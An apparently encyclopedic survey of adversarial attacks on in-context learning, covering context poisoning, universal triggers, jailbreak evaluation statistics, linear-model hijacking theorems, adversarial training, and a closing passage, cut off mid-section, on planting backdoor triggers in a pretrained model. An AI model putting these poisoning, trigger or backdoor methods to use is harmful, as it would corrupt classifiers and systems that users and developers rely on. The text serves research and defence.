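# Adversarial manipulation of in-context learning in language and vision models

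## How models learn from examples in the prompt, and what an attacker can change

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to perform a task from examples placed in its input, with no change to its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output). The term comes from work on large language models, which continue a text word by word, but some image models and models for tabular data now take labelled examples in the same way. Adversarial manipulation of in-context learning means deliberately crafting the input, or the model itself, so that the model gives wrong answers, gives an answer the attacker chose, or produces material its developers trained it to withhold. Most of the research dates from after 2020, though one of its main tools, a short string of words that misleads a model on nearly any input, is slightly older.

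### A small sentiment task

Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews and sends a language model this text:

> Choose positive or negative.
>
> Review: The jokes fall flat and the plot drags. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:

The two labelled reviews are the demonstrations, also called shots. The unlabelled review is the query, and the context is everything that comes with it, here the instruction and the demonstrations. The model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If "positive" gets 0.81 and "negative" gets 0.14 (invented figures), the predicted label is "positive". Nobody has trained a sentiment classifier. If English words and their French translations replace the reviews, the same model with the same weights will translate instead.

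Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, write such a prompt as $p = [I; C; S(x_Q, \_)]$. Here $I$ is the instruction, $C$ is the sequence of demonstrations, $S$ is the template ("Review: … Sentiment: …") and $x_Q$ is the query, with its label left blank. The semicolons mean that the pieces of text are joined in order. The pieces may come from different people, but the model receives them as one string, so a change to any of them can shift the two output probabilities.

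*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method famous with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as its input could hold. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt in such cases or recognises one it saw in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often reserve the term "in-context learning" for cases where the model appears to learn something new, while the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to activate knowledge already acquired in pretraining. The difference affects what an attacker can achieve by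 swapping the labels on the two reviews above. The swap may do little if the reviews only activate what the model already knows about sentiment, but it could reverse the model's answers if the model takes the link between words and labels from the demonstrations. Both probably happen to some degree, and the balance may differ between models.

Even without an attacker, a model's answers depend on details of the prompt that ought not to matter. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collects findings that, on some tasks, changing only the order of the demonstrations can move a model from near-random to state-of-the-art performance, and that models are more likely to predict answers that appear towards the end of the prompt. An attacker who can only reorder unaltered examples therefore already has some influence over the output.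 A study of altered demonstrations must also show that the alteration had more effect than reordering alone would have had.

### Zero-shot prompting and the two kinds of fine-tuning

Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction but no demonstrations. The attacker then has no examples to mislabel and can change only the instruction, the query or the model.

In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer takes a pretrained model, usually adds a small output layer for the labels, and updates the weights on a labelled dataset. Brown and colleagues say this dataset usually has thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. After fine-tuning, the input contains only the item to classify.

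Prompt-based fine-tuning is the method most easily confused with in-context learning, because it also uses a worded prompt and few examples. To classify movie reviews, for example, the developer puts each review in a template with a blank, such as "It was a ___ movie", and trains the model to fill the blank with a word that stands for the right label. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, did this with 16 labelled examples per class on most of their tasks. Unlike in-context learning, this method changes the model's weights, and the examples are no longer in the input when a query arrives. A mislabelled example does its damage during training, so editing the prompt can't undo it. The phrase "prompt-based classifier" covers both methods, so it is worth checking which one an experiment used.

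Results for one way of adapting a model may not hold for another. Xu and colleagues searched a pretrained model for short misleading strings, which then flipped 49.9% of correct answers on average in classifiers made by prompt-based fine-tuning. Against ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers, strings from an adapted search did barely better than random words. Ordinary fine-tuning is still not safe, because this attacker never saw the finished classifier, and one who can see it does far better, as the 2019 experiments described below show. None of these classifiers had demonstrations in its prompt, so the figures do not measure in-context learning.

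### What the attacker changes, sees and wants

A threat model describes what an attacker can change, what they can see and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by these dimensions and by the stage at which they happen. For predictive systems, it places poisoning (tampering with training data or the model) at the training stage and evasion (tampering with the item to be classified) at deployment. Tampering with demonstrations, called "context poisoning", fits neither category well, because demonstrations act like training data but are supplied at deployment.

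| What the attacker changes | Usual name | A realistic route |
|---|---|---|
| The query | Evasion | A review, email or web page that the attacker writes and a classifier later reads |
| The text of the demonstrations | Context poisoning | A shared library of prompt examples, or a model that ships with ready-made ones |
| The labels of the demonstrations | Context poisoning | A scraped dataset whose labels come from public ratings or user feedback |
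| The selection or order of the demonstrations | Context poisoning; a clean-label attack if every label stays correct | A searchable store of examples that accepts outside contributions |
| The pretrained model | Backdoor, if a trigger later sets off a chosen output | A model posted for others to download |

Early systems used one fixed set of demonstrations for every query. Luo and colleagues review the newer practice, in which a retriever searches a corpus of solved examples and places the best matches for the query in the prompt, most often those closest in wording or meaning. Some of the corpora in their survey contain human feedback or free-form text. An attacker who can add entries to such a corpus does not need to edit the prompt directly. Writing entries that resemble the expected queries may be enough to make the retriever place them in the prompt.

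Zhou and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker, a publisher who releases a model and appends extra words to the demonstrations on the system side, leaving the instruction and the user's query unchanged. This scenario is narrower than a poisoned library because users must run the attacker's prompt, though people readily adopt prompts written by others.

A real attack can fit several rows of the table. A backdoor attacker usually has to tamper with training to plant the backdoor and then alter the input to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is the only class of attack in the literature that requires control of both. *SoK* (2025), a systematisation of work on prompt security, handles such overlaps by giving each method every label that applies. It records the attacker's access first, then the point at which the attack intervenes.

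Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker can see all of it, including the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model is nearly in that position. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues count both services that return probabilities and services that return only labels as query access, but the two differ a good deal in practice. An attacker who sees probabilities can tell that an added word lowered "positive" from 0.81 to 0.70 and continue in that direction, while an attacker who sees only labels would notice no change.

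Aims differ too. A spammer is content with any error that lets the message through. A seller may want a chosen answer, such as "positive" for every review of a product, whatever the review says. A third aim applies only to models with safety training: to obtain content that the model would otherwise refuse. An input that achieves this is a jailbreak, and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of harmful compliance, does it by in-context learning. Vassilev and colleagues file wrong predictions under integrity violations and have a separate category, misuse, for the circumvention of a generative model's restrictions. (Their taxonomy also covers attacks that slow a system down or extract private data.)

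### Universal triggers

An attacker who must craft a new change for each query has a lot of work to do, and needs access to the model every time. A universal trigger removes that burden. It is one fixed string that the attacker adds to any input. The idea in language processing goes back to Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, who adapted it from work on images, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had described universal perturbations in 2017. (Behjati and colleagues studied universal attacks on text classifiers in parallel.) Their definition is an optimisation problem:

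$$\mathbf{t}_{adv}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{t}_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y},\, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is an input drawn from a dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $\mathbf{t}_{adv}$ is the added string, $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to $\tilde{y}$. The trigger is the string with the lowest average loss over the dataset. An attack on a single input $\mathbf{t}$ needs only $f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t}) = \tilde{y}$ for that input.

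Averaging the loss over inputs favours strings that work moderately well on all of them over strings that work very well on some and fail on others. For a classifier, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label. An attacker might want three positive reviews labelled "negative" and have two candidate strings. String A raises the probability of "negative" to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for losses of 0.11, 0.11 and 2.30 and a mean of 0.84. String B raises it to 0.6 on all three, for a lower mean of 0.51. If there are only two labels, B also flips all three reviews, while A flips two.

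Wallace and colleagues found their triggers with white-box access. The search starts from filler words and uses the model's gradients, which measure how the loss changes as each input word changes, to estimate which replacement word would lower the loss most. It then makes that replacement and repeats the process. They built the triggers on one part of the data and measured them on another, which would show whether a trigger only fit quirks of the examples used to build it.

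On a sentiment classifier, adding three words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding one word cut accuracy to 46%, and adding ten cut it to 13%. The attack was also tested on models trained on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. One ordinary word made a model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The attack was weak on pairs that really were contradictions, where accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 points on average.

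The result was lopsided because the best trigger words occur in SNLI mostly alongside the label the attacker wanted. To check this, Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and took the words most strongly associated with that label straight from the dataset. These words alone pushed one model's accuracy on entailment pairs below 4%. The models had therefore learned the association as a shortcut, which the trigger exploits. This explanation did not hold for question answering, where words picked by association alone worked only slightly better than inserting the attacker's answer with nothing around it.

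Transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was built on, varied just as much. A third SNLI model, not used in the search, lost about 90 points on entailment, slightly more than the two models attacked directly. In question answering, a trigger for "who" questions produced the attacker's exact answer 48.3% of the time on the model it was built for and between 4.2% and 21.9% of the time on three others. White-box access to one model can therefore substitute for access to another, but how well it does so has to be measured in each case.

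### How to read attack figures

If a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 reviews correctly, its clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified inputs) is 85%. If an attacker then adds a trigger to all 1,000 reviews and the classifier mislabels 425 of those 850, the attack success rate is 425/850, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is (850 − 425)/1,000, or 42.5%, provided the classifier still mislabels the other 150.

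The two percentages describe the same event with different denominators. Xu and colleagues count only items that the model originally got right, as in this example. A third denominator makes sense when the attacker wants one particular label. Suppose half the reviews are positive and the attack makes the model answer "positive" every time. Accuracy over the whole set is then 50%, which looks like partial damage even though the attack fully succeeded. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting accuracy on positive and negative reviews separately.

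A backdoored model that performed badly on ordinary inputs would soon arouse suspicion, so a backdoor study needs to report clean accuracy, measured on inputs without the trigger, as well as the attack's success on inputs with it.

*Random changes.* Adding random words to a review can flip the label. Xu and colleagues found that randomly selected words flipped between 4.0% and 33.0% of the correct answers on their six tasks. Suppose that random strings of the same length as the trigger flip 170 of the 850 reviews in the example, or 20%. The trigger flips 50%, and that full figure measures the harm to the victim. But the search for the trigger accounts for only 30 of those 50 percentage points, so only those 30 need to be explained by how the trigger works. For an attack on demonstrations, the matching control is a random relabelling or reordering of the same size.

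Xu and colleagues give their attacker three strings and count an item as flipped if any one of them works. If each string alone flips 20% of the 850 reviews, the set scores 20% when all three flip the same reviews, 48.8% ($1 - 0.8^3$) when they succeed independently, and 60% when they flip entirely different ones. Three mediocre strings can therefore look almost as strong as the single trigger above. This count is fair when the attacker can see the outcome and try again, but it overstates the danger from someone who can post only one review. The control needs the same number of tries, and Xu and colleagues did give each of their random sets three strings.

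With enough tries, this effect can outweigh other differences between methods. If each of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this formula to a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising, while the other drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. They also sent plain requests, without a jailbreak, to the chat model Llama 2 7B, sampled 50 responses to each, and recorded at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had a reported success rate of 88%, but that study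 used a different judge, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable. Even so, repeating the plain request looks like the baseline that any multi-try jailbreak should exceed.

The average success rate alone does not predict this inflation, which also depends on how much the success rate varies between requests. If one request in five always succeeds and the others never do, the overall success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 50. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, the overall rate rises from 20% after one try to nearly 100% after 50.

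With 425 flips in a sample of 850, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 percentage points either side of 50%. With 25 flips in a sample of 50, it extends about 14 points, which is wide enough to cover many of the gaps between rival attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites the same warning about small evaluations of language models.

A human or automated judge has to decide whether an attack worked, which is harder for a jailbreak than for a sentiment label. Zhou and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful when the output contains none of the standard refusal phrases, so a page of nonsense would count. Chouldechova and colleagues show how judging errors affect the reported success rate. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, the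 expected reported rate is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on one system, compared with 90% and 30% on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

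## Linear models: why one altered example can control a prediction

An attacker usually has to search for a change to the prompt that works, because nobody can write down what a large language model computes from its demonstrations. But when a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) is reduced to one simplified layer and trained to predict numbers, its prediction is a short formula, so an attacker can calculate the change they need with ordinary algebra.

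### One layer as one step of gradient descent

In this setting, each demonstration is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$. The features $x_i$ are a list of $d$ numbers, and the label $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ is the sum of each feature times its own weight. The weights $w$ are hidden and differ from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise them. It has to infer them from the demonstrations and apply them to the query's features $x_q$.

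A textbook way to do this is gradient descent. Start with the guess $w = 0$, measure the squared error on the $n$ demonstrations, $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, and move the guess in the direction that reduces this error fastest. One step of size $\eta$ changes the guess to $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which predicts

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

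An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can compute the same sum. It scores each demonstration by comparing it with the query, then adds up the demonstrations' contents, weighted by their scores. Standard attention first passes the scores through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and add up to 1, while linear attention omits this step. If the score is $x_i \cdot x_q$ and the content is the label $y_i$, the output of linear attention is the formula above, up to a constant.

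von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that weights with this effect exist and then checked whether ordinary training finds them. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, mostly with ten demonstrations and ten features. Its error matched that of one gradient step, and its predictions were almost identical. They expected the finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full transformers.

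Later work, including *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), refined the picture. A trained layer can also rescale the features before comparing them, which puts a matrix $W$ into the formula:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, x_i^{\top} W x_q.$$

The prediction is still a weighted sum of the context labels. Nothing in it limits how much a single term can contribute.

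### The arithmetic of one changed label

Suppose there is only one feature, which equals 1 in every demonstration and in the query, and $W = 1$. The prediction is then the mean of the labels, so four demonstrations labelled 2 give a prediction of 2. An attacker who wants a prediction of 10 needs the labels to sum to 40. The three unaltered labels sum to 6, so the attacker changes the fourth to 34. With forty demonstrations, the labels must sum to 400 and the 39 unaltered ones sum to 78, so the altered label must be 322. The longer context makes the altered label more conspicuous but no harder to calculate. A model that used the median would predict 2 in both cases, however large the altered label.

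Now suppose the system rejects labels outside the range 0 to 10, so the attacker's best option is to change a 2 to a 10.

| Demonstrations | Labels changed from 2 to 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.02 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 400 | 100 | 4 | 2 |

Each changed label moves the mean by $8/n$, so one bad example loses its influence as the context grows, while changing a quarter of the labels moves the mean by 2 at any length. Adding demonstrations therefore reduces the influence of an attacker who can edit a single line, but not of one who wrote a quarter of the corpus from which the system randomly draws its demonstrations.

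The attacker could also leave the label at 2 and change the feature. Only the product of the two enters the sum, so a feature of 17 has the same effect as a label of 34. Even an example that follows the true rule, $y = 2x$, can distort the prediction. Replacing the fourth demonstration with the pair (17, 34) raises the prediction to 146, because a single gradient step does not correct for unusually large features. Ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line by fully minimising the squared error, would still predict 2.

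### Single-token hijacking

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, turned this weakness into a theorem. They call an attack a hijacking if it forces the model to output a specific value, $y_{bad}$, and they call each altered demonstration a token. Their attacker knows the model's weights, the query and all the other demonstrations, and may use numbers of any size. Replacing any one demonstration is then enough to produce any $y_{bad}$, with probability 1 over the random draw of the features. If the attacker inserts a demonstration with ordinary features $x_{adv}$, the label it needs is

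$$y_{adv} = \frac{n\,y_{bad} - \sum_{\text{others}} y_i\, x_i^{\top} W x_q}{x_{adv}^{\top} W x_q}.$$

In the example with four demonstrations, this is $(40 - 6)/1 = 34$. Alternatively, the attacker can keep any nonzero label and solve for the features. The theorem covers the model at every point during training, so stopping early or training for longer would not prevent the attack. But the proof assumes idealised training, with infinitely many tasks, infinitely small steps and a particular starting point.

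The demonstrations affect the prediction only through the sum of the products $y_i x_i$, so an attacker who controls both the features and the label of one demonstration can set that sum to any value. This lets the attacker replace the whole rule that the model applies, without knowing the query. In the example, the label 34 changes the slope from 2 to 10, so the prediction at $x = 3$ becomes 30 instead of 6. An attacker who can change only a label has less freedom, because the effect depends on how well that demonstration's features align with the query.

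An attacker who can change only a demonstration's label needs a much larger change than one who can choose its features. Anwar and colleagues used 20 features and 40 demonstrations, with features and hidden weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, so a typical label has a size of about 4.5. If $W$ is the identity matrix, moving the prediction by 4.5 takes a label change of roughly 40, about nine times the size of an ordinary label. An attacker who chooses the features can point the feature vector in the query's direction. With an ordinary label, that vector then needs to be only about twice its usual length to move the prediction by the same amount.

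A similar asymmetry appeared in a more realistic architecture. Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with standard softmax attention on the same regression tasks. These models used the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but were not trained on text. No formula gives the attack here, so the attacker starts with a demonstration set to zero and uses gradients to adjust it, bringing the output closer to the target. On average over 1,000 prompts and three training runs, altering the features of one demonstration brought the output very close to the target, while attacks on labels generally had to alter several demonstrations.

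### Do larger transformers use the same method?

If a GPT-2-style model also carried out one step of gradient descent, an attack calculated from the linear formula should work on it. Anwar and colleagues found that the calculated examples made such a model's predictions much worse but did not move them to the chosen value. On single-layer linear models trained in the normal way, the same examples moved predictions almost exactly to the target. The reason given in the theorem is therefore at most part of why the larger models are vulnerable.

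Other researchers had proposed that such models perform ordinary least squares, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Attacks also transferred poorly between least squares and the transformers. Their predictions diverged further as the attack's target moved away from the true answer, and the gap was larger when the attack had been built on the transformer. This suggests that the transformer has weaknesses that least squares lacks.

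Attacks transferred well between transformers with three or six layers that differed only in the random seed used in training. They transferred progressively worse between larger transformers, even though these performed about equally well on normal prompts. Anwar and colleagues take this as a hint that identical training recipes can produce different in-context algorithms, but they acknowledge that the same algorithm with different internal settings could give the same result. Having a large model's architecture and training data may therefore not be enough for an attacker to design a targeted attack on it. It may still be enough to cause errors, because that takes less precision than forcing a chosen prediction.

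### Training against altered demonstrations

Anwar and colleagues attribute the linear model's failure to its inability to spot and discard outliers. Statisticians have worked for decades on regression methods that can do this, but efficient methods for data with many features have appeared only in roughly the last ten years. It would be useful if a model could learn such a method from examples.

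The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Anwar and colleagues generated an attack on each training prompt with five gradient steps, altering either one or three demonstrations. They trained some models this way for all 500,000 steps, and others for 500,000 normal steps followed by 100,000 adversarial ones. Both groups were about equally robust, so a developer could probably add the protection to an existing model.

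Models trained on three altered demonstrations also resisted attacks that altered seven, particularly when the attacks changed features. Training against altered features gave only modest protection against altered labels, and vice versa. Training against altered labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against altered features reduced it very little. Anwar and colleagues call this success surprising, given how hard robust regression is, and warn against expecting the same on more complex tasks. Researchers have since applied adversarial training to other kinds of in-context learner. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, for instance, a model learns to choose actions while a population of attackers learns to falsify the rewards it sees.

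A different architecture can also help. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) analyses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that combines linear attention with a nonlinear gate. When Mamba is trained on prompts in which some demonstrations carry added outliers, its attention gives more weight to demonstrations that share the query's relevant pattern, and its gate suppresses the corrupted ones. The paper's guarantee depends on that training and covers outliers in the demonstrations' features when the query is clean.

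Much as in the bounded example, more demonstrations could reduce the effect of a fixed number of altered ones in the GPT-2-style models, but gave no noticeable protection when the attacker altered a fixed proportion. These models do not simply average labels, so the arithmetic above is only an analogy for them. Each model was also trained at the context length used to test it, so these results do not show what happens when a user lengthens the prompt of an existing model.

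Adding layers brought no consistent improvement.

### Context hijacking with true statements

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion, that more layers make a model more robust, for an attacker who may only say true things. They started from context hijacking, an effect that Jiang and colleagues described and named in 2024. Three sizes of the actual GPT-2 language model all complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the prompt first states that Nadal is not good at playing basketball, and repeats it often enough, they answer "basketball". The 12-layer model switched after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after eleven. Deeper models also needed more repetitions on average across four types of task.

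These models differ in width and total size as well as in depth, so the comparison alone can't show that depth is responsible. Li and colleagues therefore built a theory that isolates the effect of depth. In it, a model sorts points into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, that lie on either side of a boundary. The boundary's direction varies from prompt to prompt around a typical direction, which the model can memorise in training. This memory lets it answer fairly well with no demonstrations, as GPT-2 does about Nadal.

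In this clean-label attack, the attacker builds a hijacking example by moving the query to the boundary, just far enough that the opposite label becomes correct. The example is as similar to the query as a correctly labelled example of the other class can be. The attacker then fills the context with $N$ copies of it.

Li and colleagues show that a linear transformer with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent, starting from the memorised direction. They also show that the best step size shrinks as either the number of layers or the length $n$ of the training prompts grows. Because all the hijacking examples are identical, each step removes the same fraction of the model's disagreement with them. After $L$ steps, the fraction that remains is roughly

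$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{L}\right)^{L},$$

where $c$ is proportional to $Nd/n$ if one ignores logarithmic factors. With $c = 0.5$, a one-layer model keeps 50% of its disagreement, a two-layer model 56% and an eight-layer model 60%. Many small steps therefore pull the model less far towards the hijacking examples than one large step does. More copies raise $c$ and make the attack stronger, and longer training prompts lower it.

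The benefit of depth levels off quickly in this calculation, since no number of layers can raise the remaining fraction above 61%. The rise from two repetitions to eleven in GPT-2 probably has other causes too. The theorem shows that an upper limit on the error falls with depth, but doesn't prove that every shallower model does worse. In experiments with trained linear transformers, deeper models and models trained on longer prompts kept a higher accuracy, but all of them fell to 50%, the level of guessing, with enough hijacking examples.

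The findings of Li and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues about depth may be compatible. Li and colleagues restrict the attacker to repeating truthful examples whose labels are +1 or −1, and smaller steps do defend against that attacker. Anwar's attacker optimises the altered numbers against the specific model, and can compensate for a smaller step with a larger change. The two groups also studied different architectures and tasks, so neither result settles how depth affects a deployed model.

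### Clean demonstrations and an altered query

The attacks so far alter the context and leave the query clean. Evasion attacks do the reverse, which raises the question of whether robustness acquired in pretraining carries over to a new task that the model learns from clean demonstrations. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) answered this question for a single linear layer in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*.

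Kumano and colleagues studied data with a few strong features, which track the class closely, and many weak ones, which track it only slightly. In an image, the shape of an object might be a strong feature and its fine texture a weak one. The attacker can shift every feature of the query by a small amount $\epsilon$, which hardly affects a strong feature but can reverse a weak one. They proved that standard pretraining leads the layer to give every feature the same weight. Adversarial pretraining with a suitable $\epsilon$ leads it to weight each feature by how strongly that feature tracks the label in the demonstrations.

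One test case has 10 strong features of average size 1 and 90 weak features of average size 0.1, and the attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon = 0.2$. With equal weights of 1, the evidence for the correct class adds up to $10 + 9 = 19$. The attacker can subtract $100 \times 0.2 = 20$, which flips the answer. With weights of 1 on the strong features and 0.1 on the weak ones, the evidence is $10 + 0.9 = 10.9$ and the attacker can subtract only $0.2 \times (10 + 9) = 3.8$. In an experiment on data of this kind, the attack reduced the standard model's accuracy from 100% to 0% and the adversarially pretrained model's from 99% to 95%. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the standard model fell from 94% to 4% and the adversarially pretrained model from 93% to 72%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), where adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 21% to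 34% and lowered clean accuracy from 68% to 64%.

The protection fails if weak features vastly outnumber strong ones. In the extreme case, the best one-layer model that adversarial pretraining can produce outputs zero for every query, even though some simple classifiers would be robust on all the training tasks.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extends the analysis to many layers and to features of any strength. In each task, the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points centred on opposite sides of the origin. The clouds have the same shape in every task but a new random orientation, which the model must infer from the demonstrations. The attacker can move the query a limited distance in any direction. The benchmark is the robust Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack,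 even with full knowledge of the task.

With $T$ pretraining tasks and $N$ demonstrations per task, a sufficiently deep transformer that minimises the adversarial training loss comes within roughly $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$ of this benchmark on new tasks. Standard pretraining leaves a gap that does not close even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, unless all the directions that help separate the classes have the same variance, in which case the two optima coincide. Kumano discloses that generative AI tools supplied parts of the proofs and reports checking all of them.

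The gap exists because the best classifier for clean data is not the best one under attack. If the features vary independently, the clean optimum gives feature $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its mean for the positive class and $\lambda_i$ its variance. A small but very consistent difference between the classes therefore gets a large weight. The robust optimum uses the weight $\mu_i/(\lambda_i + \tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with how far the attacker can move the query. In an invented example, one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The clean optimum weights them 1 and 10. If the attacker can move the query by 0.2, the robust optimum weights them about 0.82 and 0.45. Kumano's error formula gives the following comparison of the two classifiers.

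| Weights | Error on clean queries | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean optimum | 8% | 50% |
| Robust optimum | 15% | 20% |

More demonstrations can't make the standard model more robust, because they only let it estimate the vulnerable weights more precisely. Kumano's simulations with 100 features show signs of this. As the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 1,000, the standard model's clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 98.4%, while its accuracy under attack fell from 63.5% to 45.1%, with wide variation between runs. The adversarially pretrained model improved on both measures, from 84.8% to 94.0% on clean queries and from 67.8% to 77.6% under attack.

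Robust learning also needs more demonstrations. A standard prediction needs one demonstration to get within a fixed distance of its optimum, while a robust prediction needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, to get equally close to its own. Quadrupling the number of features would double the number of demonstrations that a robust prediction needs.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax attention on photographs, where the model had to distinguish two classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 77.4% to 67.0%. The attacker altered a compressed numerical summary of each image, not its pixels, so these figures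 do not measure robustness to altered photographs.

### What separates these models from deployed ones

The single-token theorem assumes that numbers can be arbitrarily large. In a sentiment prompt, the label is either "positive" or "negative", and no label is 17 times as strong as "positive". Mislabeling one review is therefore closer to the bounded example, and an attacker who wants more influence has to get it through the wording, as later sections describe for real language models.

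In softmax attention, however, the weights add up to 1 but need not be equal. A demonstration that matches the query far better than the rest can take nearly all the weight in a layer, no matter how many others there are. The $1/n$ decline therefore holds for models that spread their attention, and an attacker who can imitate the expected query may avoid this decline.

The theory also leaves out the order of the demonstrations. The linear models have no information about position, so the altered example works equally well anywhere in the prompt. In a language model, however, just reordering the demonstrations can change the answers considerably.

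Finally, most of these models are trained and tested on only one family of tasks, with simple random data. Kumano's unseen tasks have the same means and variances as the training tasks and differ only in orientation. A language model learns from a huge and varied body of text, and its users can ask for tasks unlike any in an adversarial training set. Kumano and colleagues expect that only large companies could afford adversarial pretraining at that scale, and it is unknown whether the benefits would persist.

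## Universal triggers against prompt-based text classifiers

The attacks on linear models depend on knowing the weights. Someone who posts invented news or abuse usually can't inspect the platform's classifier, or even find out which labels it uses. But the classifier may have been built from a language model that anyone can download. Xu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the public model to prepare short phrases that work against classifiers built from it, even ones the attacker has never seen.

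Xu and colleagues trained these classifiers with prompt-based fine-tuning, which is related to in-context learning but updates the model's weights on a few fill-in-the-blank examples. They used 16 examples per class on four tasks and 64 per class on two harder ones. The experiments therefore show how much of a pretrained model's weakness remains after a little fine-tuning. In-context learning does not update the weights, so at least as much weakness might remain. However, demonstrations in the prompt might make the model's answers more stable, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

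The starting point was RoBERTa-large, a masked language model, which is pretrained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on either side. Prompt-based fine-tuning reuses this ability. To detect hate speech, for example, the developer can place "[ ___ speech ]" next to a post and compare the probabilities of "hate" and "harmless" at the blank.

### Planting triggers in pretraining

One of the two attackers in the study releases a tampered model and waits for developers to build on it. This attacker does not know the later tasks, so they can't teach the model that a certain string means "harmless". Instead, they tie each string to a fixed internal state. To fill a blank, RoBERTa-large first computes an embedding for it, a list of 1,024 numbers from which it then derives a probability for every word. The attacker chooses $K$ rare strings $t_i$ and $K$ target lists $v_i$, and continues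 the pretraining with an additional loss:

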